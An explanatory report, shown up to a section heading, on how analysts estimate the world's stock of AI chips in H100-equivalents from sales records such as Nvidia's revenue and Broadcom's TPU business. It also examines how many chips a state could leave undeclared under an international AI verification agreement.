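# How many AI chips exist, and how many a state could hide from a treaty

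## What is counted, and what a treaty would compare it with

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which consists of vast numbers of simple multiplications and additions that can be done in parallel. Companies link thousands of these chips together in data centres. Many proposals for international agreements on AI start from chips because the number a company or country holds largely determines how large a model it can train and how many copies it can run. In principle, chips can also be counted, since each has a manufacturer, a buyer and a power supply, whereas a trained model is a file that is easy to copy.

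Six companies design most AI chips. Nvidia, the largest, sells graphics processing units (GPUs). Its H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024 but has since been displaced by its Blackwell generation. Google designs the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Amazon the Trainium, and AMD the Instinct series. In China, Huawei designs the Ascend chips, and the much smaller Cambricon designs the Siyuan. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts Nvidia's share at about half of all units shipped by late 2025 and more than 66% of the computing capacity.

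Most of these companies do not make their own chips. Outside China's domestic production, one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes nearly all AI chips, and three suppliers make most of the specialised memory they use. Because so few firms handle the supply, analysts can learn a good deal about the total from their accounts.

Public counts omit some AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the organisation's chip database, leaves out the in-house chips of Meta and Microsoft, Intel's Gaudi line and chips from start-ups such as Cerebras. It estimates that together these probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, partly on the informal reasoning that a company that had reached AMD's scale would be talking about it more. The database also excludes gaming cards, which can do small-scale AI work. The parties to an agreement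 would have to decide whether it covers such hardware, since a tenth of the world's AI computing power would be too much to ignore.

### One unit for unlike chips

A bare count of chips misleads, because some do more than ten times the work of others. Epoch AI therefore converts its counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), and so do most of the estimates discussed from here on. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database itself, defines the conversion this way:

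H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

"8-bit" refers to the short number format that developers now use for much of the work of training and running models. "Dense" means that the figure excludes any speedup from hardware that skips zeros. Google's TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many dense 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. A million H20s, the weakened chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, count as only about 150,000 H100e.

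The table lists at least one chip from each of the six designers. The ratios come from Epoch AI's documentation or from dividing capacity by units in its January 2026 data table.

| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.3 |
| Instinct MI300X | AMD | 1.3 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 |
| Siyuan 590 | Cambricon | 0.26 |
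| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 |

A claim that a state has hidden 100,000 chips could therefore mean 15,000 H100e or 230,000. The two units are especially easy to confuse for late 2025, when the designers had shipped about 20 million chips, which by coincidence came to about 20 million H100e. The two numbers have since diverged as newer chips replace older ones. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the computing power of those shipments doubled. The roughly 800,000 chips shipped in the third quarter came to 2 million H100e.

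One weakness of the unit is that it relies on paper specifications, while a chip's speed on a real model also depends on its memory and its links to other chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines these features into an index of how well hardware runs AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps). By that index, the world's capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. The newest chips are evidently more useful for running agents than their H100e rating suggests, and a hidden stock of them would be too.

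### Shipped, installed and retired chips

Shipments are the chips designers deliver in a given period. The stock is the total delivered so far, minus those owners have retired. Epoch AI tries to count chips that have reached the customer and are ready to install, whether or not anyone has switched them on.

The delay between delivery and operation makes a large difference to the count. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips totaling about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running at that date if chips take one quarter to go into service, and about 12 million if they take two. Nobody knows the true lag worldwide. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported about three months in May 2025 and "within weeks" by the end of that year, but Nvidia may book a sale to a server maker well before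 the final customer receives anything. An inspector who counted only working chips at the end of 2025 could have found 4 to 8 million H100e fewer than the sales records showed, even if no state had hidden any.

Retirement matters much less, at least for now, because most of the stock is new. Epoch AI puts a chip's working life at three to six years and does not subtract retired chips. The stock tripled during 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of the year. The rows for 2022 and 2023 in Epoch AI's table add up to roughly 1.6 million H100e, so even if owners had scrapped every one of those chips, the total at the end of 2025 would fall by only about 8%. The allowance for retired chips will have to grow if sales level off, since a larger share of the stock will then be old.

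### The world total and its revisions

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a cumulative total of more than 15 million H100e, which would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the servers and buildings around the chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the release to 8 January 2026. By May, Epoch AI put the total for chips sold through the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e.

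Most of that increase seems to come from new sales rather than a correction. The Nvidia accounts in the original model ran only to October, and Epoch AI puts the total at the end of September 2025 at about 16 million, close to the January figure. The last quarter of the year added about 4 million.

Some revisions do correct errors, usually after a company discloses something. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based largely on the size of two data centre sites and guesses about their share of Amazon's total. Late that month, Epoch wrote in a note in the data table that it was relatively confident the number exceeded 2 million. On 5 February Amazon gave the figure as 1.4 million. The difference of 1.1 million chips is equivalent to about 0.7 million H100e, only 3% to 4% of the world total. Adding designers to the list also changes the total,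 though Cambricon, which the January release did not cover, sold only about 110,000 of its main chip in 2025, equivalent to less than 30,000 H100e.

Epoch AI last updated the database on 24 November 2026. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) gives the accompanying growth rate. Since 2024, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. In 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT, it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, appear in the accounts.

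These figures give a rough estimate of the present stock. If quarterly additions grow 2.5 times a year, or about 26% a quarter, from the 4 million H100e added in the last quarter of 2025, the next three quarters would add about 5, 6.3 and 7.9 million. The total at the end of September 2026 would then be about 39 million. Multiplying the 16 million of a year earlier by Li's growth factor of 2.6 gives about 42 million, if that factor describes the whole stock and not just new sales.

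A third estimate is higher. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that about 60 very large sites represent about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed computing power, as of July 2026. That implies a total of about 44 million, whereas the sales trend gives about 31 million for the end of June. The 12 million includes sites still under construction, which may account for much of the gap. About 40 million H100e delivered by the end of September 2026 is a reasonable working figure, though its second digit is unreliable.

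With growth this fast, the date of a count matters nearly as much as its accuracy. A single quarter's shipments now make up about a fifth of everything ever delivered, so two honest counts taken three months apart would differ by that much.

### What a 90% interval means

Chip designers seldom publish exact sales, so analysts estimate the totals with models. The inputs, such as the average price of a chip or the share of revenue that came from one product, are also uncertain, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation to see how the uncertainties combine. They give each input a range of plausible values, draw one value at random from each range, calculate the number of chips, and repeat this many times. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* describes how the median of the results becomes the central estimate and the 5th and 95th percentiles become the ends of a 90% interval,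 which the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true number.

The width of the uncertainty interval varies from chip to chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 791,000 H100s and H200s (H100s with more memory) in the third quarter of 2024, with an interval from 676,000 to 930,000. For Google's TPU v5e in the same quarter, the central estimate is 358,000 and the interval runs from 216,000 to 535,000, so the top is about two and a half times the bottom. Epoch AI describes a factor of about two as typical across the database.

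Such an interval reflects only the uncertainties the analyst put into the model. If everyone has misread how a company books its revenue, the simulation will return a narrow range around a wrong number. Some of the intervals do not come from a revenue model. The notes to the Huawei rows describe their ranges as "relatively unprincipled" and caution against taking them too literally. This caveat is important because Chinese chips would matter a great deal to a treaty.

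### From a count to a declaration

An agreement limiting what states may do with AI would need a way to check compliance. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine how that might work for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and divide the task in two. Inspectors would have to confirm that the uses of computing power a state declares are what it claims. They would also have to confirm that there are no undeclared uses, either in data centres they already know about or in hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips.

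Both halves need a baseline declaration, the list of chips and sites that a state declares when the agreement begins. Several of the tools that Baker and colleagues propose, such as devices that intercept the data passing between chips or sensors that record their power use, work on chips that inspectors can reach. A chip missing from the list gets no such device. If a state leaves out a large stock at the start, careful monitoring of everything else will not reveal it, and inspectors must rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, or on arithmetic.

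The arithmetic is where the world total comes in. If every state made a declaration, then:

undeclared chips = chips shipped − chips retired − chips declared

Chips still in warehouses or in transit count as declared by whoever holds them. Any error in the estimate of the total stock carries over in full to the estimate of undeclared chips. On a stock of 40 million H100e, a 10% overestimate would add 4 million nonexistent H100e to the undeclared total, and an underestimate of the same size could conceal 4 million real ones.

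The error in the world total is different from the number of chips a single state could hide, so the rest of the discussion treats them separately. Suppose the world total is badly wrong because analysts misjudged how many TPUs Google installed in its own American data centres. A state that never received those TPUs could not hide any more chips because of that error.

Inspectors could not learn from an exact world total which state was hiding chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including the chips that China makes itself, and 72% in the United States. If a state held a tenth of a world stock of 40 million H100e and declared only three-quarters of its share, it would be hiding 1 million. Inspectors who knew the world total could tell, at best, that 1 million were missing somewhere. To find out where, they would need evidence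 of what that state imported, what it manufactured, and what reached it outside the official record. A state's hidden margin is the largest undeclared stock it could hold without the available evidence contradicting its declaration.

Analysts disagree about how large that margin is, partly because some start from the world total and others from what a state could hide. One view is that the stock can be counted, since a handful of companies sell nearly all of it and the biggest, Nvidia, reports its revenue every quarter. Sceptics argue that public counts, even if useful for studying the industry, are far too imprecise for an agreement to depend on. A third view is that a state could hide only about one percent of the world's computing power, which would be some 400,000 H100e at today's stock.

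## The case that AI chips can be counted from sales records

Some people think inspectors could know the world's stock of AI chips because so few companies handle them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out this argument at length. When it was written, Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. In 2020, TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung held the rest. TSMC depended on machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns on silicon, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them.

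ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a state would struggle to build a second supply chain without other governments knowing. Sastry and colleagues mention a dissenting view that factories could make high-end chips without these machines, but significantly less efficiently. That matters for China, which cannot buy the machines but makes its own AI chips. Nvidia is also less dominant when Google's and Amazon's in-house chips are counted, with closer to two-thirds of all AI computing capacity. But the buyers are nearly as concentrated as the sellers. According to Epoch AI (2026), Nvidia's four or five largest customers have accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue since 2024.

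AI chips are also expensive. At $25,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $2.5 billion. Because Nvidia is publicly traded in the United States, it has to report that money as revenue in accounts that auditors check every year. The sale adds to reported revenue whoever the buyer was and wherever the chips went next, so an estimate that starts from revenue includes chips that later go missing. This is true even though nobody would spot the sale by looking at the total, since Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data centres in the quarter to October 2026 alone.

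Inspectors would presumably know more than outside analysts do, because a treaty could oblige Nvidia to hand over its records of how many chips it has sold. Sastry and colleagues, who discuss an international registry of AI chips, think public information can show roughly who has a lot of computing power but is too coarse to rely on alone. An outside estimate would then serve mainly as a check on the official one. If a company's declared sales did not fit its published revenue, inspectors would have grounds to ask why.

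### Following chips instead of searching for data centres

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue from similar facts that inspectors should track chips through the supply chain and rely less on finding secret data centres. They have in mind a cheating state with plenty of money and skill.

Their main reason is distributed training, in which a developer spreads one training run over several distant sites. A run that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 sites with 5,000 each. Scher and Thiergart think that a state determined to break an agreement would accept a cost penalty of, say, 30%. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. When they wrote, some 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts, so power use alone would hardly reveal such a site. The work chips do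 per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so the same computing power needs less and less electricity. They conclude that a state could probably hide each cluster "if they have the chips to begin with". A good count of chips, unlike a search for buildings, would help establish whether a state has them.

Searching buildings would also waste much of the inspectors' effort. More than 80% of the electricity that data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI, and some of the buildings house classified government networks that no state would readily open to foreigners. Inspectors would have far fewer factories to check, since fewer than 20 are needed to make the world's AI chips.

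Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and data centres, but they expect monitoring chips to be more reliable. Their case is most convincing for future chips. No inspector watched the roughly 40 million H100e already delivered leave the factory, so anyone drawing up a baseline would have to reconstruct their history, starting with how many chips there were.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

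Epoch AI has attempted that reconstruction for Nvidia, and Epoch AI has more confidence in the result than in its figures for any other designer. The calculation is simple:

chips of one type sold in a quarter = compute revenue × share from hardware × share from that type ÷ average price

The figures for compute revenue come almost directly from Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reports sales for its data-centre division, which exclude gaming cards and chips for self-driving cars, and has divided them into "compute" and "networking". Epoch AI mostly ignores networking, which covers the cables and switches that join chips together. The table gives the amounts in billions of dollars, and its last row comes from HotHardware's *NVIDIA Reports Record Earnings As AI Data Center Revenue Soars*.

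| Period | Data-centre revenue | Compute revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Feb 2022 – Jan 2023 | 15.0 | 11.3 |
| Feb 2023 – Jan 2024 | 47.5 | 38.9 |
| Feb 2024 – Jan 2025 | 115.3 | 102.3 |
| Feb – Oct 2025 | 131.4 | 111.0 |
| Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | 62.3 | 51.3 |

Nvidia's financial year ends in January, so its quarters don't match calendar quarters. Epoch AI estimates calendar-quarter sales by assuming that sales ran at a constant rate within each financial quarter.

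Compute revenue includes some software and rented computing, but these made up only about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion total in 2024. Epoch AI therefore treats 95% to 99% of compute revenue as hardware. The possible error up to this point is only a few percent.

Dividing the revenue among types of chip takes more judgement, because Nvidia does not consistently publish sales by model. When presenting quarterly results, its executives said that H100 revenue was well above that of the A100, the previous flagship, by January 2023. They put Blackwell revenue at $11 billion for the quarter to January 2025, about a third of data-centre sales, and at nearly 70% of compute revenue in the next quarter. Epoch AI uses remarks like these to estimate each chip's share of revenue in each quarter.

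Nvidia never separated H200 sales from H100 sales, so Epoch AI counts the two chips together as Hoppers, after the name of their generation. Epoch AI also sets sales of the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip, to zero because so little information exists.

Prices are the weakest input. Nvidia publishes no price list for its main AI chips, and large customers negotiate, so Epoch AI estimates a price range from press reports and analysts' estimates. The A800 and H800 in the table, like the H20, are versions that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export controls. The B200 and B300 are the two main Blackwell chips.

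| Chip | Approximate share of revenue | Price range Epoch AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Dominant through late 2022 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 and H200 | About 80% in 2023–2024, 15–20% in early 2025 | $27,000–35,000 to 2023; $25,000–32,000 in 2024; $22,000–30,000 in 2025 |
| A800 and H800 | About 20% together through late 2023 | H800: $25,000–35,000; A800: reportedly about $10,000 |
| H20 | About 13%, Feb 2024 – Apr 2025 | $10,000–15,000 in 2024; $10,000–13,000 in 2025 |
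| B200 | Majority by mid-2025 | $33,000–42,000 |
| B300 | Majority by late 2025 | $38,000–49,000 |

The reports behind these ranges disagree, partly because they give prices for different things. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that the eight H100 chips in a server cost $24,000 each, while the complete server cost about $34,000 per chip. The right price to divide revenue by depends on how often Nvidia sells the complete server. One 2023 estimate put complete servers at 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which would mean that parts other than the chips made up less than 10% of that revenue. Epoch AI widens its price ranges instead of modelling the server market in detail.

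Epoch AI estimated Blackwell prices from several sources, which gave different figures. In March 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a B200 would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI estimates that the chip costs about $6,400 to make, which implies a price of $25,000 to $32,000 at Nvidia's usual profit margins. Most customers, however, buy Blackwells in racks of 72. SemiAnalysis puts the price of a rack at $3.2 to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 a chip, and the bank HSBC puts it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 a chip, but part of that money pays for networking. Epoch AI settled on $35,000 to $40,000 a chip and then widened the range at both ends, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled". For the B300, which has more memory, it added 10% to 20%.

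If all $11 billion of Nvidia's Blackwell revenue in the quarter to January 2025 came from chips sold at $42,000 each, the company sold about 260,000 chips. At $33,000 each, it sold about 330,000.

Epoch AI runs the division as a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing prices from a log-normal distribution. Under that distribution, a price is as likely to be above 1.2 times the median as below the median divided by 1.2. For A100s in the first quarter of 2022, the simulation gives a median of 147,645 chips and a 90% interval from 113,423 to 191,482. These figures cover only the part of the quarter after Nvidia's financial year began on 31 January. The top of the interval is 1.7 times the bottom, and the highest A100 price in the model is 1.5 times the lowest, so most of the uncertainty seems to come from price.

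### The Hopper sum and Huang's disclosure

On 28 October 2025, Huang gave the public an unusual chance to check such counts against Nvidia's own figures. According to the transcript *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025), he told a conference in Washington that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs over the generation's life and had already shipped 6 million Blackwells. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) adds that Hopper had brought in $100 billion.

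Dividing $100 billion by 4 million gives an average of $25,000 per Hopper, close to what many analysts had reported. But that price does not fit Nvidia's accounts very well. Epoch AI multiplied each quarter's compute revenue by Hopper's share and got a total of about $126 billion. At $25,000 a chip, that revenue would mean 5 million Hoppers, which Huang is unlikely to have rounded down to 4 million. At $30,000 a chip, it would mean 4.2 million, which does round to 4 million. Epoch AI therefore leans towards the higher price and the lower count.

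That leaves $26 billion unexplained. Huang may have rounded to a memorable number, or left out server equipment that the accounts include. Some of the money could have come from the L40, but one analyst forecast only $2 to $3 billion of L40 sales for 2023, and Epoch AI finds it hard to believe the total came close to $20 billion. Epoch AI may also have assigned too little revenue to the A100, to Blackwell or to software.

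The full model, which uses separate prices for each year, estimates Hopper sales through October 2025 at 4.3 million, about 7% above Huang's 4 million. Epoch AI had already used Huang's number to set the prices, so the close match does not independently confirm the model. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a bug that had made the model use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. After the fix, the model's estimate exceeded the number of Hoppers Nvidia had apparently sold, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total ended up almost where it had been before.

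The adjustment was reasonable, since a chief executive's count is better evidence than press reports about prices. But because of it, the Hopper figure is not a test of how well the method works without such a count. An analyst who had not heard Huang's speech and used the commonly reported price of $25,000 would have estimated 5 million chips, 25% too many.

The scope of Huang's count is also slightly unclear. Huang said that it left out China "and Asia", then called it "just the West", then said again that it excluded China. Epoch AI interprets this as excluding only China, which is probably right. If the count also left out Japan, Taiwan and the rest of Asia, Nvidia sold more than 4 million Hoppers outside China, and the close match with 4.3 million is partly luck.

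### Six million Blackwells, or three

Huang's speech made clear that his figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs counted each die, a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, as one GPU. Each Blackwell chip joins two dies in one package, so the figure equals 3 million chips as Epoch AI counts them. A buyer or an inspector would probably count them the same way.

CRN's report gives the 6 million figure without this explanation and misstates the 4 million Hoppers as 4 billion. Nvidia's own naming has also been inconsistent. In October 2025 it called its next rack the Vera Rubin NVL144, after the 144 dies inside, but the rack it now ships is called the Vera Rubin NVL72. A treaty that limited "GPUs" without defining the word would invite a dispute over a factor of two.

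Epoch AI's model put Blackwell sales through October 2025 at 2.54 million chips (1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s), 15% below Huang's figure of 3 million. Rounding cannot explain the gap, since 2.54 million chips contain about 5 million dies and Huang said 6 million. This is the more informative of the two comparisons because Epoch AI does not describe adjusting Blackwell prices to fit Huang's disclosure.

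Epoch AI suggests several possible causes without choosing among them. Its Blackwell prices may be too high, perhaps because it priced every chip as part of a rack when some customers bought cheaper single chips or the less powerful B100. Its split between B200s and B300s may be wrong. Or Epoch AI may have counted some Blackwell revenue as Hopper revenue.

Epoch AI's 2.54 million Blackwells would have brought in about $100 billion, or $39,000 each, at the middle of its price ranges. For 3 million chips to bring in the same revenue, the average price would have to fall to about $33,000, which is at the bottom of the range for the B200 and well below the range for the B300. That price is possible, since it lies within the $30,000 to $40,000 that Huang first quoted.

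Huang's own forecast, however, suggests a higher price. In the same speech, he expected Nvidia to sell 20 million Blackwell and early Rubin GPUs, or 10 million packages, for a total of $500 billion through 2026. That is $50,000 per package. If the total includes networking, and networking's share is 18%, as it was for data-centre revenue in one recent quarter, about $41,000 is left for the chip. The forecast includes Rubin chips, which probably cost more, but it gives little support to an average Blackwell price of $33,000.

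Moving revenue from Hopper to Blackwell in Epoch AI's estimate would reconcile Huang's three numbers better than a cut in prices would. Another 460,000 Blackwells at $39,000 each would account for about $18 billion. Taking that from Hopper would leave it with $108 billion, much nearer to Huang's $100 billion, and would imply about $27,000 per chip for 4 million chips. Epoch AI doubts that it misallocated so much, however, because Nvidia's comments about the split were fairly specific.

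The model estimates 6.84 million chips across the two generations, about 2% fewer than the 7 million in Huang's account. The totals are close because the model overestimated the number of older chips and underestimated the number of newer ones, and these errors partly cancel. The error in computing capacity is larger because the newer chips are far more powerful. If a Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100e, the model's estimate of capacity is about 7% too low.

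An estimate with an error of 7% would be accurate enough for most purposes, such as studying how fast the industry grows, but the error is more of a problem for a treaty. The missing 460,000 Blackwells alone amount to more than 1 million H100e, at a time when the whole world had fewer than 20 million. Few of these chips could plausibly have gone into a secret stock, though. About half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue came from a handful of very large companies, whose own records would show what they received.

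Huang's figures also exclude sales in China, so they can't test the part of the model that might matter most in an agreement with China. That part has to be compared with other analysts' estimates. According to Reuters, analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024 for more than $12 billion. Epoch AI's assumptions imply about 1.1 million (13% of the $102.3 billion in compute revenue for the year to January 2025, divided by $12,200 a chip). But Epoch AI drew on the analysts' estimate when it set the H20's price, so the match is only weak evidence for the model.

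### What Nvidia has disclosed since

Nvidia's later statements are harder to compare with a chip count. In March 2026, Nvidia reported that Huang expected at least $1 trillion in revenue from 2025 through 2027. That figure describes demand in dollars, and converting it to chips would require prices, which are in doubt.

In February 2026, Nvidia said in its *NVDA Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that customers had deployed nearly nine gigawatts of infrastructure built on Blackwell, a figure that comes closer to a test. The revenue method gives a rough count for the same date. If nearly all of the $51.3 billion in compute revenue for the quarter to January 2026 came from Blackwells at about $43,000 each, Nvidia sold another 1.2 million that quarter. Adding them to Epoch AI's October estimate gives about 3.7 million, and adding them to Huang's count gives 4.2 million.

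Nine gigawatts would then be 2.4 kilowatts per chip on the model's count, or 2.1 on Huang's. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips, so the implied ratings are about 1.2 and 1.1 kilowatts, both plausible for Blackwell. The comparison is precise enough to reveal an error of a factor of two, such as a confusion between dies and chips, but not to settle a disagreement of 15%. Some of the chips sold by January had also probably not yet been installed.

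The price problem returns with each new generation of chips. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports the first quarter of substantial Rubin sales. The $20 billion figure gives analysts the revenue share they need for the model, but the number of chips depends on the price. Nvidia would have sold 400,000 chips at $50,000 each, but fewer than 290,000 at $70,000. For Hopper, analysts had three years of reported prices and eventually a count from Huang. They have much less information about Rubin, just as it becomes a large part of Nvidia's sales.

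The estimate also depends on how Nvidia breaks down its revenue. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the November filing, divides the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue by type of customer: $60.1 billion from the giant cloud and internet companies and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. This may help inspectors see who has the chips, but it does not separate chips from other products such as cables. An analyst with only the total would have to guess the compute share, which has varied between 82% and 89% over the last three financial years. That range would put compute revenue for the quarter between $88 billion and $96 billion. The error is modest compared with the uncertainty about prices, but it would affect the one step of the model that has so far had almost no error.

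### Companies whose accounts say less

Even complete accounts record sales rather than production. When Epoch AI compares chip sales with the supply of components, it has to adjust for chips that Nvidia and AMD have made but not yet booked as revenue. A treaty would also need to cover these chips, though inspectors could ask the companies how many they hold.

The method is weaker for AMD because its accounts are less detailed. AMD is listed in the United States and, like Nvidia, reports its data-centre revenue every quarter, but that revenue combines the Instinct AI chips with ordinary server processors. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) had only two firm figures for 2024, both from AMD. Instinct sales exceeded $5 billion for the year, and sales of AMD's main AI chip family passed $1 billion in the second quarter. The paper estimates the other quarters by interpolation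 and by judging how well each product was selling.

For the second quarter of 2025, You and colleagues estimated that AI chips accounted for 25% to 40% of AMD's $3.24 billion in data-centre revenue, or between $0.8 billion and $1.3 billion. The top of that range is about 1.6 times the bottom, and uncertainty about prices widens the range of possible chip counts further. They put the price of the MI325X, one of the chips AMD was then selling, at $10,000 to $20,000. If AMD had sold only that chip, it could have sold anywhere from 40,000 to 130,000. An analyst using Nvidia's accounts is unsure of only a few percent of the hardware revenue.

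AMD is too small for this to affect the world total much. Google, Amazon and Huawei are a more serious problem because analysts have even less sales data for them. Google and Amazon mostly install their chips in their own data centres, and for Huawei, Epoch AI has to combine other analysts' estimates.

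## The case that published counts are too uncertain for an agreement

Nvidia's chips are the easiest to count, but the revenue method still gave a figure 15% below the company's disclosed Blackwell sales. Other designers' chips provide about a third of the world's AI computing capacity, and for most of these designers outsiders have no source as informative as Nvidia's accounts. Analysts infer the number of Google's chips from a supplier's revenue, first inferred Amazon's from two building sites, and estimate Huawei's largely by comparing one another's figures. Sceptics argue that rival states could not base an agreement on such numbers.

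Even people who want to count chips accept part of this argument. Sastry and colleagues think public information is too coarse for inspectors to rely on alone. Epoch AI warns readers not to treat its figures as precise, and says it compiles them to understand AI progress and its effects on society, not to analyse the industry's finances. An estimate that is off by half for one designer does little harm when the aim is to understand AI progress. An inspector needs more accuracy, because a false declaration can fit inside a wide range, and an honest one can look like cheating if the range is in the wrong place.

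### Google's TPUs and Broadcom's profit margin

Google publishes no count of its TPUs. It buys them from Broadcom, an American company that turns Google's design into a chip that a factory can make and places the orders with TSMC. Since Broadcom is publicly traded, Epoch AI can start from its revenue:

TPUs bought = (Broadcom's AI chip revenue × share from custom processors × Google's share of those) ÷ price per TPU

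price per TPU = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

The gross margin is the fraction of the price that remains after Broadcom has paid for production.

Broadcom took in almost exactly $20 billion from AI chips, including networking chips, in its 2025 financial year. Its executives have told investors that custom processors bring in 65% to 70% of the total, and Epoch AI puts them at about $13 billion for the year. Broadcom does not say how much each customer paid, but Meta disclosed that it spent about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024, because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Google was the only other major buyer of custom processors, so it must have spent roughly $7 to $7.5 billion that year. For 2025, Epoch AI used estimates that Google accounts for about 90% of these sales, and checked them against the growth of about 75% in Google's capital spending.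 Both methods put Google's spending at about $12 billion. Other analysts' estimates run from $11 to $13 billion, so this part of the calculation is probably accurate to within about 10%.

The price is harder to estimate because Google negotiates it in private. Epoch AI works out what a TPU costs to make and then adds Broadcom's margin. The production cost has four parts:

- the processor itself, whose cost depends on its size, the price of a silicon wafer and the fraction of chips that come out working
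- high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked in layers beside the processor
- advanced packaging, the process that joins the memory to the processor
- power components, the circuit board, assembly and testing

For the TPU v7, these add up to between $4,600 and $5,500.

Broadcom has never published its margin on TPUs. Early in 2024, Tan said that custom chips could earn about the same margin as the company as a whole, which was then around 75%. During 2025, Broadcom's executives indicated that the margin on custom chips was lower, and the bank UBS estimated it at 55%. When a participant in an early 2026 call with investors suggested 45% to 50%, Tan firmly disagreed. Epoch AI uses a range of 50% to 65%, with 60% as the most likely value.

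A v7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500 at a 60% margin ($5,000 ÷ 0.4). At 50% it would sell for $10,000, and at 65% for about $14,300. The same spending would therefore buy 43% more chips at a 50% margin than at 65%.

The table compares Epoch AI's estimates with figures from outside analysts and the press. The first figure in each row of the last column comes from the same semiconductor research firm.

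| Chip | Production cost | Price to Google | Median price | Outside estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 | $3,000 |
| TPU v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| TPU v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 | $4,000 |
| TPU v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 | $8,000; $12,000; $13,000 |

The outside price estimates agree well for the three older chips but not for the v7, which matters most for the present stock. The research firm estimated $8,000 per v7, the news site The Information reported $12,000, and another analyst estimated $13,000. A billion dollars buys 125,000 chips (about 290,000 H100e) at the lowest price and 77,000 (about 180,000 H100e) at the highest.

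The $8,000 figure is probably too low. If the chip costs $5,000 to make, Broadcom would earn a margin of only 37.5%, well below the one Tan dismissed. But this argument depends on Epoch AI's own estimate of the production cost, which outsiders cannot check against Broadcom's books.

Even accurate prices would not show which TPUs Google bought. $12 billion would have paid for 2.9 million v6es or 2 million v5ps, and Google publishes little about the mix. Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts, who told it that Google's production switches quickly from one generation to the next. On 29 January 2026, three weeks after releasing the database, Epoch AI revised its estimates of the mix and the margins in response to such advice. According to its *Changelog*, the revision added only 5% to the estimated number of TPUs and less than 3% to their total cost, but it raised their estimated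 computing capacity by 36%, because Google now appeared to have moved to more powerful chips sooner. An inspector using the database would have raised the estimate of Google's capacity by more than a third, even though Google had received no more chips.

Ownership is also becoming more complicated. Until recently, inspectors could have assumed that Google held every TPU. Epoch AI expected Google and Broadcom to begin delivering TPUs directly to other companies, including Anthropic, in 2026. Once they do, inspectors will no longer be able to work out how many TPUs Google holds from Broadcom's sales alone.

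### How the Trainium2 estimate went wrong

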